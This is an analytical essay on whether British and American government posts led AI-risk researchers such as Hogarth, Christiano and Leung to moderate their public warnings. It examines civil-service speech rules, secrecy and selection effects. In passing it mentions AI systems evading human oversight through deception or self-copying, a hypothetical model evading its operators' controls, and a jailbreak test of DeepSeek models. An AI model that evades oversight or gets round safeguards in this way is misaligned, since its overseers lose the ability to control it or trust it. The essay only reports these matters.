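# Whether government posts moderate the public positions of AI risk researchers

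## Who took government posts, and what would count as moderation?

Since 2023, several researchers who had publicly warned that advanced AI could kill most people or escape human control have taken posts in the British and American governments. They had previously spoken as academics, investors and company researchers, but once they were in government, anything they said in public could be taken as official policy. Did they then say less about these risks, describe them more mildly, or change their beliefs? If so, was the government post the reason?

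An "AI risk researcher" here means someone who worked publicly on catastrophic or extinction risk from AI before entering government. An "appointee" is an AI risk researcher who holds or has held a government post, paid or unpaid. "Moderation" means any weakening of a public position, whatever the cause.

### Two warnings from 2023

Two short documents, published within ten weeks of each other, are the best shared record of what these people were willing to sign before they entered government.

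In the earlier document, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, soon had to clarify in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not affect most AI research or products already on the market.

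The second document, of 30 May 2023, is a single sentence that proposes no policy. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), presented it as a sequel to the March letter, but their demands differ. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the sort of companies that had been urged to stop in the March letter. An executive could sign the May statement without promising to change anything.

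One commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, argued that the one-sentence statement attracted such an impressive list of signatories because it committed them to so little. Another reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed, later posted something like a retraction, saying he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". A signature therefore shows that someone thought the risk serious enough to deserve priority, but not how likely they thought it was, when they expected it, or whether they wanted laboratories to slow down.

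A pause in AI development is one proposed response to the risk of extinction. Someone can stop supporting a pause and still believe that AI could cause extinction, or may have believed this all along without supporting a pause.

### Which appointees signed

All six main appointees are listed as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, under the jobs they held at the time. Paul Christiano directed the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. At OpenAI, Collin Burns was on the technical staff and Jade Leung led governance work. Geoffrey Irving ran a safety team at Google DeepMind, and David Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, signed as co-author of *State of AI*, a report on the field. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the list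 is fairly solid evidence that all six signed.

The record for the pause letter is less complete. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early names, lists Krueger as entry 139 and Hogarth as entry 650, but not Christiano, Burns, Irving or Leung. The copy has 1,341 entries, some of them duplicates, while the letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Because the copy covers only about 4% of them, absence from it is weak evidence that someone didn't sign. Hogarth's listing is supported by *UK Foundation Model Task Force*, a forum post about his appointment, which says he wrote a *Financial Times* article urging a slowdown in the race towards "God-like" AI.

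Burns, Irving and Leung, three of the four people absent from the list, all worked for companies that the pause would have bound, which may have made signing harder. It did not make signing impossible, since three Google DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, are among the first 25 names in the copied list.

Two of the six, Hogarth and Krueger, are on record calling for a pause or a slowdown. If either stopped doing so in office, that change would need explaining. If Christiano or Leung said nothing in office about a pause, their silence was not a change, on the evidence of these two documents. People who discuss "doomers who went quiet" can easily credit someone with a demand they never made, and then count its absence as a retreat.

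### What the two institutes do

The British institute began as a taskforce. The UK government announced its chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI system from which developers build many products.) The taskforce had an initial £100 million, and ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. From the outset, they gave it two aims: to lead research on AI safety and to help the country seize AI's opportunities. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce later in 2023, and then the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security", so the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names.

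Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and started as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff assess new AI models, including their abilities relevant to national security, and work on ways to reduce the risks they find. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

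ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the American centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

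When an institute stops publishing, everyone who works there is likely to say less in public, including people whose views have not changed, so an appointee's silence does not by itself show moderation.

### Who held which post

Christiano's post is advisory. When the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board, he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and had worked at the centre and its predecessor under two administrations. He agreed to recuse himself at the centre from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Leung was much closer to political power. She was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and the chief technology officer of UK AISI until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She left those full-time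 roles for personal reasons and took on lighter ones, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

| Appointee | Government post | Dates | Type of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser, CAISI; earlier at the US AI Safety Institute | Began under Biden, continued under Trump; still in post when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board | Adviser with outside roles |
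| Collin Burns | US government; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI | From 2023 | Outside chair |
| David Krueger | Research role, Frontier AI Taskforce; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research post, UK AISI; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Jade Leung | Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and chief technology officer, UK AISI | Began after May 2023; ended September 2026 | Prime minister's adviser, with a full-time institute post |
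| Jade Leung | Vice-Chair, UK AISI, and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce | From the end of September 2026 | Adviser with outside roles |

Without the exact date on which someone started, nobody can reliably separate the statements that person made before taking the post from those made during it. A warning issued a week before the start date could be wrongly counted as one made in office. The type of post also matters, because a career civil servant, a chair who keeps a private business and an adviser who answers to a prime minister work under different rules and run different risks when they speak.

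### Quieting, softening and a change of mind

Moderation can take three forms, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Quieting means making fewer public statements about the risk. It is the easiest form of moderation to detect, because it only requires counting statements, but it is also the least informative. An appointee may post less for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they think AI is. The work may be secret, a press office may have to clear every sentence, the institute may have stopped publishing, or a full-time job may leave no time for arguing online.

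Softening means stating the same belief in milder words, or leaving out its most alarming part. For example, a hypothetical researcher who used to write that AI "could kill everyone" might now write of "serious risks to national security" while still believing the original claim. Finding softening requires comparing the content of statements, preferably on the same question and to similar audiences, because people speak differently to a parliamentary committee than they write on a forum.

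A change of mind means coming to believe that the risk is smaller or that a different policy is right, so the milder words are sincere. The best evidence is an explicit revision with reasons, such as a lower probability than the same person gave earlier or an argument that a pause would now do harm. People can change their minds about policy without changing their minds about risk. For example, the 2023 letter tied its demand to systems more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold that developers crossed long ago. A signatory may have stopped repeating that demand only because it is out of date.

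A fall in the number of public statements shows only that someone has become quieter. Whether they have softened depends on what they said, and a change of mind may not show in public at all. For example, someone who cuts back to two statements a year but is blunter each time has become quieter without softening.

Softening and a change of mind are the hardest pair to tell apart from outside, because both produce milder statements. What officials say after leaving government offers a partial test. If a former official soon returns to the old language, they probably kept the belief but held back because of the post. If the milder language persists, a change of mind becomes more likely, though someone who hopes for another appointment has reasons to stay polite. A return to strong language could also reflect new evidence, such as an alarming AI system that appeared in the same month.

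Either co-optation or leverage could explain any moderation that occurs. Co-optation means that an institution weakens its critics' criticism by taking them in. Leverage means that insiders knowingly give up some public voice so they can change government or company decisions from inside. Both explanations predict quieting, so a count of posts cannot distinguish between them. There may also be a selection effect, in which milder people apply or governments choose them, so that appointees were already milder than other researchers before taking their posts.

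### A comparison with researchers outside government

An appointee's record needs a baseline, because public debate about AI has itself shifted since 2023. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A researcher publishes 40 posts a year, and 10 of them mention extinction. After taking a government job, she publishes 8 a year, and 2 mention extinction. Over the same period, the share of posts that mention extinction rises from 20% to 30% among comparable researchers outside government.

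| Invented example | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointee: posts a year | 40 | 8 | −80% |
| Appointee: posts mentioning extinction | 10 | 2 | −80% |
| Appointee: share mentioning extinction | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| Outside researchers: share mentioning extinction | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

The volume has fallen by 80%, so she has plainly gone quiet. Her share has not moved, and if one looked at her alone one would find no softening. Set against her peers, she has softened by 10 percentage points:

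(25% − 25%) − (30% − 20%) = −10 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among people who did not take a post from the change in the person who did, to try to cancel out whatever affected everyone. She "softened" only relative to the others, who became more outspoken while her own mix of subjects stayed the same. Whether that counts as moderation depends on whether one thinks she would otherwise have done the same as them.

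The main assumption, which nobody can check by observation, is that her share would have risen by the same 10 points without the post. The form of the assumption also affects the answer. If her share had instead grown by half, as her peers' did, it would have reached 37.5%, and the gap would be 12.5 points.

Comparing appointees with people outside government is worthwhile because outside opinion has shifted. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a 2026 letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the means to control the pace of development. The signatories from OpenAI included its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, who had both signed the extinction statement in 2023. An appointee who repeated her 2023 position word for word in 2026 could look cautious beside them. But company employees are an imperfect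 comparison group, because they see unreleased systems, have their own employers to consider, and may speak up about pacing because their management has already made the subject safe to discuss.

Better comparisons would match each appointee with someone who was in a similar position before the appointment. The 2023 lists include some candidates. Jakob Foerster and Michael Osborne, both then academics at Oxford, signed both documents, as Krueger did. Rohin Shah led an alignment team at Google DeepMind when Irving led a safety team there, and Miles Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI when Leung led governance work there. These matches are based only on job and signature. The people could still differ in temperament, fame and appetite for public argument, which probably determine how much a person posts.

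The method also counts every mention as a warning. A post that dismisses fears of extinction still mentions extinction, so someone has to read the posts and classify them by meaning, ideally without knowing which came from the period in office. Wider duties can also lower the share of warnings. When Leung left her full-time roles, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building the institute, but also with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones across the country. An adviser with duties like these could issue as many warnings as before and still see their share drop, because she now has other things to announce. The comparison also fails if the appointments change the behaviour of researchers outside government. A researcher might speak more often because a well-known colleague has gone into government and fallen silent.

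The small number of posts is then the main problem. In the invented example, a rise of 10 points would have taken the appointee's share of posts mentioning extinction to 35%, or 2.8 of her 8 posts. The actual number was 2, so the whole finding rests on a difference of 0.8 posts. With one more mention, her share would have been 37.5%, and she would have appeared slightly more outspoken than her peers. Chance alone could easily produce the gap. If each of her 8 posts independently had a 35% probability of mentioning extinction, she would mention it in two or fewer posts about 43% of the time.

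Adding the other appointees helps only somewhat, because a single exception among the six would make the result unconvincing. If government posts had no effect and each person were equally likely to become milder or sharper, all six would become milder by chance only one time in 64. But at least five would do so 7 times in 64, or about 11% of the time, which is too often for most researchers to accept the result as evidence.

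Even if all six changed in the same direction, the result would be misleading, because the calculation wrongly treats them as independent cases. They lived through the same product launches, elections and changes of political mood, and several served the same British institute or its forerunner. They also differ in ways that make an average hard to interpret. Krueger came from a university, where he could say more or less what he liked, while Burns, Irving and Leung came from companies with reputations to protect. Those three already worked for an interested party before they joined government, so the move may have replaced one set of constraints with another.

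With about half a dozen people, the useful evidence is biographical. It includes dated statements by the same person on the same question at different times, reasons given at the time, rules that forbade a particular remark, and a return to earlier language after leaving the post. This evidence can make one explanation more convincing than another for Hogarth or Christiano, but it cannot show how often government posts moderate critics.

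## What may an official say in public about extinction or a pause?

If a rule forbade an appointee to make a remark, its absence doesn't show that the appointee softened or changed their mind. Both governments publish most of their rules on what officials may say, so this explanation for silence is easier to check than most. "AI could cause human extinction" is a forecast, while "The government should halt frontier training" is a demand for a policy that would stop companies from building the most capable new AI models.

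No British or American law specifically bans officials from warning that AI could cause human extinction or from calling for a pause. Whether they may do so depends on who they are, whether they are speaking for the government, who approved the words beforehand, and whether the words reveal anything secret. Officials can usually warn of extinction more easily than they can call for a pause.

### Impartiality and clearance in Britain

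*The Civil Service code*, the UK Government's 2015 statutory guidance, requires British civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality means serving governments of any party equally well, whatever one's own politics. Civil servants must keep the confidence of current ministers while ensuring that a future government could trust them too. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials may not frustrate it by declining to carry it out.

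Predicting extinction is largely compatible with this duty, because it is a claim about what a technology might do. Publicly calling for a pause conflicts with the duty unless ministers already want one, because the official is campaigning against a policy that she may have to carry out. If an opposition party makes the same call, she also ends up on one side of an election argument.

Inside government, the Code requires officials to give ministers advice based on evidence, take account of expert opinion and not ignore inconvenient facts. A researcher who thinks extinction is a real possibility arguably has a duty to tell her minister so when it bears on a decision. Because she can give this warning in a memo but not in a newspaper article, she appears to people outside government to have stopped giving it, although she is making the same argument to a smaller and more powerful audience.

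Civil servants also need ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the government added this requirement to the Code in 2015. It applies whatever the subject or the official's opinion, but whoever decides whether to permit an interview about extinction can take the official's likely opinions into account.

The Civil Service Management Code has a wider rule that covers articles and talks. Officials must clear in advance any material for publication or public discussion "which draws on official information or experience", a passage that the Cabinet Office minister Georgia Gould quoted in an answer to Parliament in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025). The rule would cover a conclusion that a researcher reached by testing models at UK AISI, but it might not cover a theoretical paper that she began at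 a university. Most cases are less clear, because someone who tests AI systems for a living would struggle to show that her opinion about extinction doesn't draw on that experience.

These duties are part of the contract between civil servants and their employer, according to the Civil Service Commission's *The Civil Service Code*, so someone who breaches them by giving an unauthorised interview risks disciplinary action, not prison. Officials who believe an instruction conflicts with the Code can complain to a manager, then to a nominated officer and finally to the Commission. If they still cannot carry out the instruction, they must resign. Because this procedure deals with breaches of the Code, it offers little to an official whose complaint is that the government's AI policy is reckless.

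### The speaking ban of 2025

The rules became tighter for a few months from June 2025. White and Thomas, of the Institute for Government, disclosed that the Prime Minister's communications team had issued private guidance on who should speak for the government. The guidance barred officials from events with question-and-answer sessions. Markson (2025), in *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'*, reported that the ban applied to mid-ranking and senior officials and also covered events where organisers expected journalists.

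This would rule out most conferences where AI researchers meet. It would also rule out audience questions, the most revealing part of a talk. An official can prepare a careful paragraph about "serious risks", but someone may then ask whether she means extinction and, if so, why the government isn't stopping it.

Critics soon signed a letter to *The Times* calling the guidance a mistake. They included Alastair Campbell, a former Downing Street communications director, and John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, as Civil Service World reported in *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance*. The government then retreated. By July the head of the civil service had confirmed that officials could still take questions from audiences in their own sector, and that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media engagements. In October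 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds wrote that civil servants should speak publicly about their responsibilities, but that ministers should be the government's "primary voice". Under the clarified guidance, officials may still need extra approval when the media are likely to attend, according to Markson (2025) in *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*.

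The allowance for scientific experts probably helps a UK AISI researcher who wants to present a paper. It helps much less if she wants to argue for a halt to training, because she would then be giving political advice in public. An adviser to the Prime Minister may not count as a scientific expert.

The claim that the guidance had a chilling effect came from people campaigning against it. But ministers would hardly have needed to clarify that officials could meet their own sectors if every department had understood this. Anyone counting British officials' talks should therefore treat the summer of 2025 as unusual. White and Thomas found that some caution outlasted the ban, citing a recent defence conference where the Ministry of Defence imposed odd restrictions on who could speak on the record and when they could take questions.

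### Elections and official secrets

Before a British general election, civil servants avoid announcements and appearances that could influence the campaign or cast doubt on their neutrality. Rishi Sunak called the 2024 election on 22 May, the day an international AI summit in Seoul ended, and Britain voted on 4 July. These restrictions could easily explain a shortage of statements from British officials that June, without any change in their views. An official could probably delay a forecast about extinction until after the campaign, and would certainly have to delay a call for a pause, especially if the parties disagreed about regulating AI.

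Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services, and others whom ministers formally notify, commit a crime if they disclose any information about their intelligence work without authority. For other Crown servants and government contractors, the disclosure must generally be damaging and concern a listed field such as defence, international relations or crime. An official who says "AI could cause human extinction" reveals nothing of the kind, but one who says "I fear extinction because an unreleased model helped our testers to plan a nerve-agent attack" might. The Act can therefore stop people from giving their best reasons for a belief, though it does little to stop them from stating the belief itself.

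### What American employees may say

The Hatch Act is the American rule people mention most often here, but it has little bearing on statements about extinction or a pause. It restricts federal employees' partisan activity, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan group. An employee can call for a halt to frontier training without breaking the Act, but she would break it if she urged people from her government desk to vote for a candidate because he promised a halt.

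Federal ethics rules mainly concern money and the appearance of government approval. Employees generally may not take payment for outside writing or speaking that relates to their official duties. They may not use their title to suggest that the government endorses their personal opinions, although they can list it among other biographical details or, with a disclaimer, use it in a scientific journal. These rules usually allow an unpaid essay on extinction that is labelled as personal opinion. A disclaimer works less well for a call to pause. If a senior adviser at CAISI wrote that the government should halt training, reporters would ask whether the government was considering it, despite the disclaimer.

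The US First Amendment gives public employees some protection from punishment for speaking, depending on whether they spoke as citizens or as part of their job. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a teacher who had been dismissed for criticising his school board's finances in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. Human extinction is plainly a matter of public concern. But courts tend to give the employer more room to punish speech when the employee advises on policy, since the official she advises needs to trust her. Publicly calling for a pause is therefore riskier for a policy adviser than for a laboratory technician.

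*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed this protection from statements that employees make as part of their official duties. The employee in that case was a Los Angeles prosecutor who had written a memo questioning a search warrant. Under this rule, a CAISI researcher may have a constitutional defence if her employer punishes her for warning about extinction in a weekend essay. She has no First Amendment defence if she gives the same warning in a report she was hired to write, even though her expertise would matter most there.

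Rules that deter speech in advance need a stronger justification. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court stopped the government from enforcing a ban on fees for speeches and articles against most of its employees. The ban had applied even when the subject was unrelated to the employee's job. The decision would help employees challenge a blanket rule against discussing AI risk in their own time, but it would not oblige an agency to publish their findings.

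Many people who handle classified information also sign agreements to submit relevant writing to the government before publication, and for some the duty lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer lost the profits from a book because he had broken such an agreement by publishing without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. An author with this obligation may have to wait for permission to publish even an essay that contains no secrets, and the delay alone can keep her out of the fast-moving debate about AI.

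### Advisers and outside chairs

Part-time and outside appointees usually have more freedom, but someone with "adviser" in their title may not. In Britain, "special adviser" is a legal category of political appointee. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the Code need not require special advisers to be objective or impartial, and it doesn't. They must still meet its integrity requirement, which includes the rules on media authorisation and official information. A special adviser may therefore be openly partisan, but may not give an unauthorised interview calling for a halt to AI training.

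Jade Leung's former title, the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, does not show whether she belonged to this category. Either way, she probably had little freedom to disagree in public, because journalists would have treated her words as a clue to the Prime Minister's opinion. The Code applies to civil servants, so an outside chair such as Ian Hogarth, if he is not one, is bound instead by his terms of appointment and any duties of secrecy. He can also resign without losing his main career, which makes a threat of dismissal less effective.

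The American equivalent is the special government employee, whom an agency appoints to work no more than 130 days in a year. The Hatch Act restricts these employees only while they are on government business, and the ban on paid outside writing covers fewer subjects for them. Secrecy rules are not relaxed in the same way. If Paul Christiano held this status at CAISI, he would have been freer than a full-time colleague to write in a personal capacity, but would have faced the same limits on describing confidential tests.

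### Why the demand is harder

| Rule | "AI could cause human extinction" | "The government should halt frontier training" |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Code: impartiality | Usually compatible | Conflicts with duty unless ministers favour a halt |
| British media and publication clearance | Needs clearance if said to the media or if it draws on official work | Same, and ministers have more reason to refuse |
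| British pre-election period | Would probably wait | Would almost certainly wait |
| Official Secrets Act | Lawful unless it reveals protected information | Same |
| Hatch Act | Lawful | Lawful unless it promotes a party or candidate |
| US ethics rules | Acceptable as unpaid personal opinion | Acceptable, but easier to mistake for policy |
| First Amendment: private speech | Substantial protection | Less protection for policy advisers |
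| First Amendment: official duties | No protection | No protection |
| US prepublication review | Depends on the author's agreement and sources | Same |

As written, only a few of these rules treat the two sentences differently, but the sentences differ more in their effects when an official says them. An official who makes the forecast leaves the government free to choose among many responses, such as more testing, better security or an international treaty, while one who makes the demand calls for a single response and criticises ministers for not adopting it. The demand could also move share prices or lead foreign governments to think a halt was coming.

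Staff at the two institutes also face a practical difficulty. Companies have shared their unreleased models voluntarily, and they may be less forthcoming with an evaluator who calls for a halt to their main business.

Officials cannot fully separate warning about extinction from calling for a pause. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone will soon be asked why her government allows companies to build it. If she defends current policy, she may sound as though she doesn't believe her own forecast, and if she criticises it, she has in effect called for a pause. The simplest way to avoid this choice is never to make the forecast. A rule that mainly restricts calls for a pause can therefore also keep officials from talking about extinction, even when they are allowed to.

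### State secrets and company secrets

Officials who test AI systems keep two kinds of secret. Governments classify information because its release could harm national security, and only the government can declassify it. Commercial confidentiality protects a company's unreleased product, test results or trade secrets, and the company can usually waive it. In the United States, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. In Britain, the Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave.

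Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can evade its operators' controls. If the finding is confidential only because the company has not announced the model, the evaluator can discuss it once the company publishes the result, subject to the usual clearance. If the method came from an intelligence agency, the company's permission would not be enough.

British findings reach the public through companies. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI, but none found by CAISI, in documents accompanying their recent models. A government researcher's warning may therefore appear in a company's technical document, and a count of the researcher's own statements would miss it.

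A government can explain its policy while keeping some details secret. In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, and requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* also reports that the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing such models but had not publicly described its contents. Parts of the framework may deserve classification, but that would not justify keeping all of it secret.

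### Words that other countries will sign

International agreements further limit what officials say. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. The declaration does not use the word "extinction", although the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement containing it five months earlier. It also does not call for a halt to training.

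"Catastrophic" can describe the death of everyone or a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, so governments that disagreed about which to expect could sign the same declaration. Once they had, an official who spoke of "catastrophic harm" was repeating an agreed position. One who said "extinction" was going beyond it, and another delegation might ask whether her government had changed its position. A researcher who wrote about extinction in 2022 and, as an official, about catastrophic harm in 2024 has softened her words, but perhaps only because she was quoting the declaration.

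Later summit statements differed in how they treated severe risk. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers kept the idea and made it more specific, naming AI systems that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 focused on inclusion, sustainability and the public interest, and dropped the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States did not sign it. The British government objected partly because the statement did too little on national security, so the missing language does not show that British officials had stopped caring about severe risks. Governments do not have to agree on every sentence of the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write.

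### An order about the name of the technology

Since 29 September 2026, the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) has required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". An American official who wrote "AI could cause human extinction" in a government report would break the order by using the term "AI". According to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Older regulations, contracts and historical documents can stay as they are.

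Agencies adopted the new name quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, first published its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) nine years before the order. NIST modified the page the day after Trump signed the order, and its title is now the new name. The State Department extended the change to speeches, emails and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and meeting recordings to show that senior NASA officials were hurrying the work along, which concerned some employees.

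The order does not forbid officials from saying that the technology is dangerous. But its stated purpose is to make federal language reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities", and an official who adds a warning is working against that purpose. Researchers who warn about extinction have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order's term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI. An official who warns about superintelligence may now appear to be talking about any ordinary AI product.

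Keyword searches will also give misleading results. In American official documents after September 2026, "AI risk" should become rarer and "super intelligence" much more common, even if nobody in the government has changed their opinion. The order does not list employees' private writing, so their personal essays are a better source for comparing their language before and after it.

### The centre that stopped publishing

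An administration decision, rather than the employee-speech rules, imposed the most severe recent limit on American officials. CAISI used to publish evaluations of AI models. In October 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Even when CAISI could publish evidence of danger, in this case from foreign models, a politician supplied the public message. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

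In June 2026, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

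The same sources describe a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to give security more weight, while White House advisers including David Sacks worried that excessive testing would slow companies down. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for preserving the centre's power. So the evidence does not support the simple story that industry silenced its regulator. The people who stopped the reports may have wanted secrecy because they took the dangers more seriously than some of their rivals did.

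By November the reports had not resumed. According to ABC News, critics of the White House's request for informal reporting feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This argument is reasonable because the centre has a small budget and no legal power to make companies listen, but the centre has not received these benefits.

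The case for interference is also incomplete. The sources for the reporting request are anonymous, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The account gives no example of the White House changing a finding. The recent request also cannot explain why publication stopped, because that happened about five months earlier. The request and the halt could still both come from a wish to control what the government says about AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, saw such a pattern in how the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), he argued that this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should explain such important decisions publicly.

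Transformer still counted Christiano among the centre's technical talent in July 2026, a month after publication stopped, so a lack of new CAISI reports under his name since then would be weak evidence of how worried he was. A personal essay or interview from the same months would be much better evidence, because the order to CAISI concerned its model assessments, and the reporting on it does not mention a ban on employees expressing private opinions.

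## Are milder researchers chosen, or do candidates soften in advance?

Appointees may have used mild language before they were appointed. Governments may pass over the most outspoken researchers, or researchers who want a post may start softening their public statements months or years before they apply. Either way, appointees would sound milder than their peers even if nobody changed after taking office.

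The invented figures below show how many alarming public statements four researchers make each year.

| Invented researcher | Year 1 | Year 2, just before any post | Year 3, in office if appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed because she was mild | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Softened in advance, then appointed | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Appointed, then moderated in office | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Never took a post | 10 | 10 | 10 |

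Each appointee's year 3 statements need to be compared with her own earlier ones, because year 3 alone would suggest that government service had moderated all three women. The first makes two statements a year throughout, so service did not moderate her. The second's statements fell by 60% between years 1 and 2 and then held steady, so whether she has changed depends on which year is the baseline.

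Economists who study job training call a similar problem Ashenfelter's dip. People's earnings often fall shortly before they join a training scheme, so measuring from that low point exaggerates how much the scheme helped them. If researchers soften their public positions before an appointment, measuring from that point would instead hide a loss of candour. A fair baseline has to begin before the researcher started thinking about a government job, and often only she knows when that was.

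If a government picks researchers who are already mild, its posts have moderated nobody, but if researchers soften because they want a post, the prospect of getting one has moderated even those who never do. Ten researchers might tone down their writing for a single vacancy, and the nine who fail would then count as outside researchers. Their caution would make the successful candidate look more typical than she is, so a comparison with outsiders would underestimate the effect of government jobs on public debate.

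### What career advisers recommend

Most published advice on online writing recommends the opposite of softening in advance, though advisers might be expected to recommend softening if candidates routinely did it. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that helps people find work on problems such as AI risk. Its career review *AI policy in the US government* urges readers who want to enter the field to become known for their knowledge of policy, partly by writing online about AI. *Start a Substack*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, similarly argues that publishing regularly under one's own name is the clearest way to show a policy employer what one can do.

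A candidate could follow both recommendations by writing careful posts about chip exports and never mentioning that she fears extinction. But 80,000 Hours warns that officials might accidentally do harm by suggesting, even implicitly, that the risks are lower than they are. It also warns against tying AI safety to one ideological camp, which would let opponents dismiss it, and a reader could take that as a reason to choose blander words.

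The firmest advice to keep quiet concerns party politics. According to 80,000 Hours, a past association with one party, including a donation, can shut someone out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is aimed largely at technical specialists who would work for either party. It notes that donations to American candidates are public record and that many people who went into policy regret donating. It advises people who are seriously considering policy work, and are open to serving a Republican administration, to hold back on donations. One commenter argued for reversing the advice because people should defend their honest views and accept the controversy.

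Someone who follows this advice hides her party preference, which is different from hiding her beliefs about AI. But if one party came to treat talk of extinction as the other side's cause, a candidate who wanted to stay acceptable to both would have a reason to avoid the subject.

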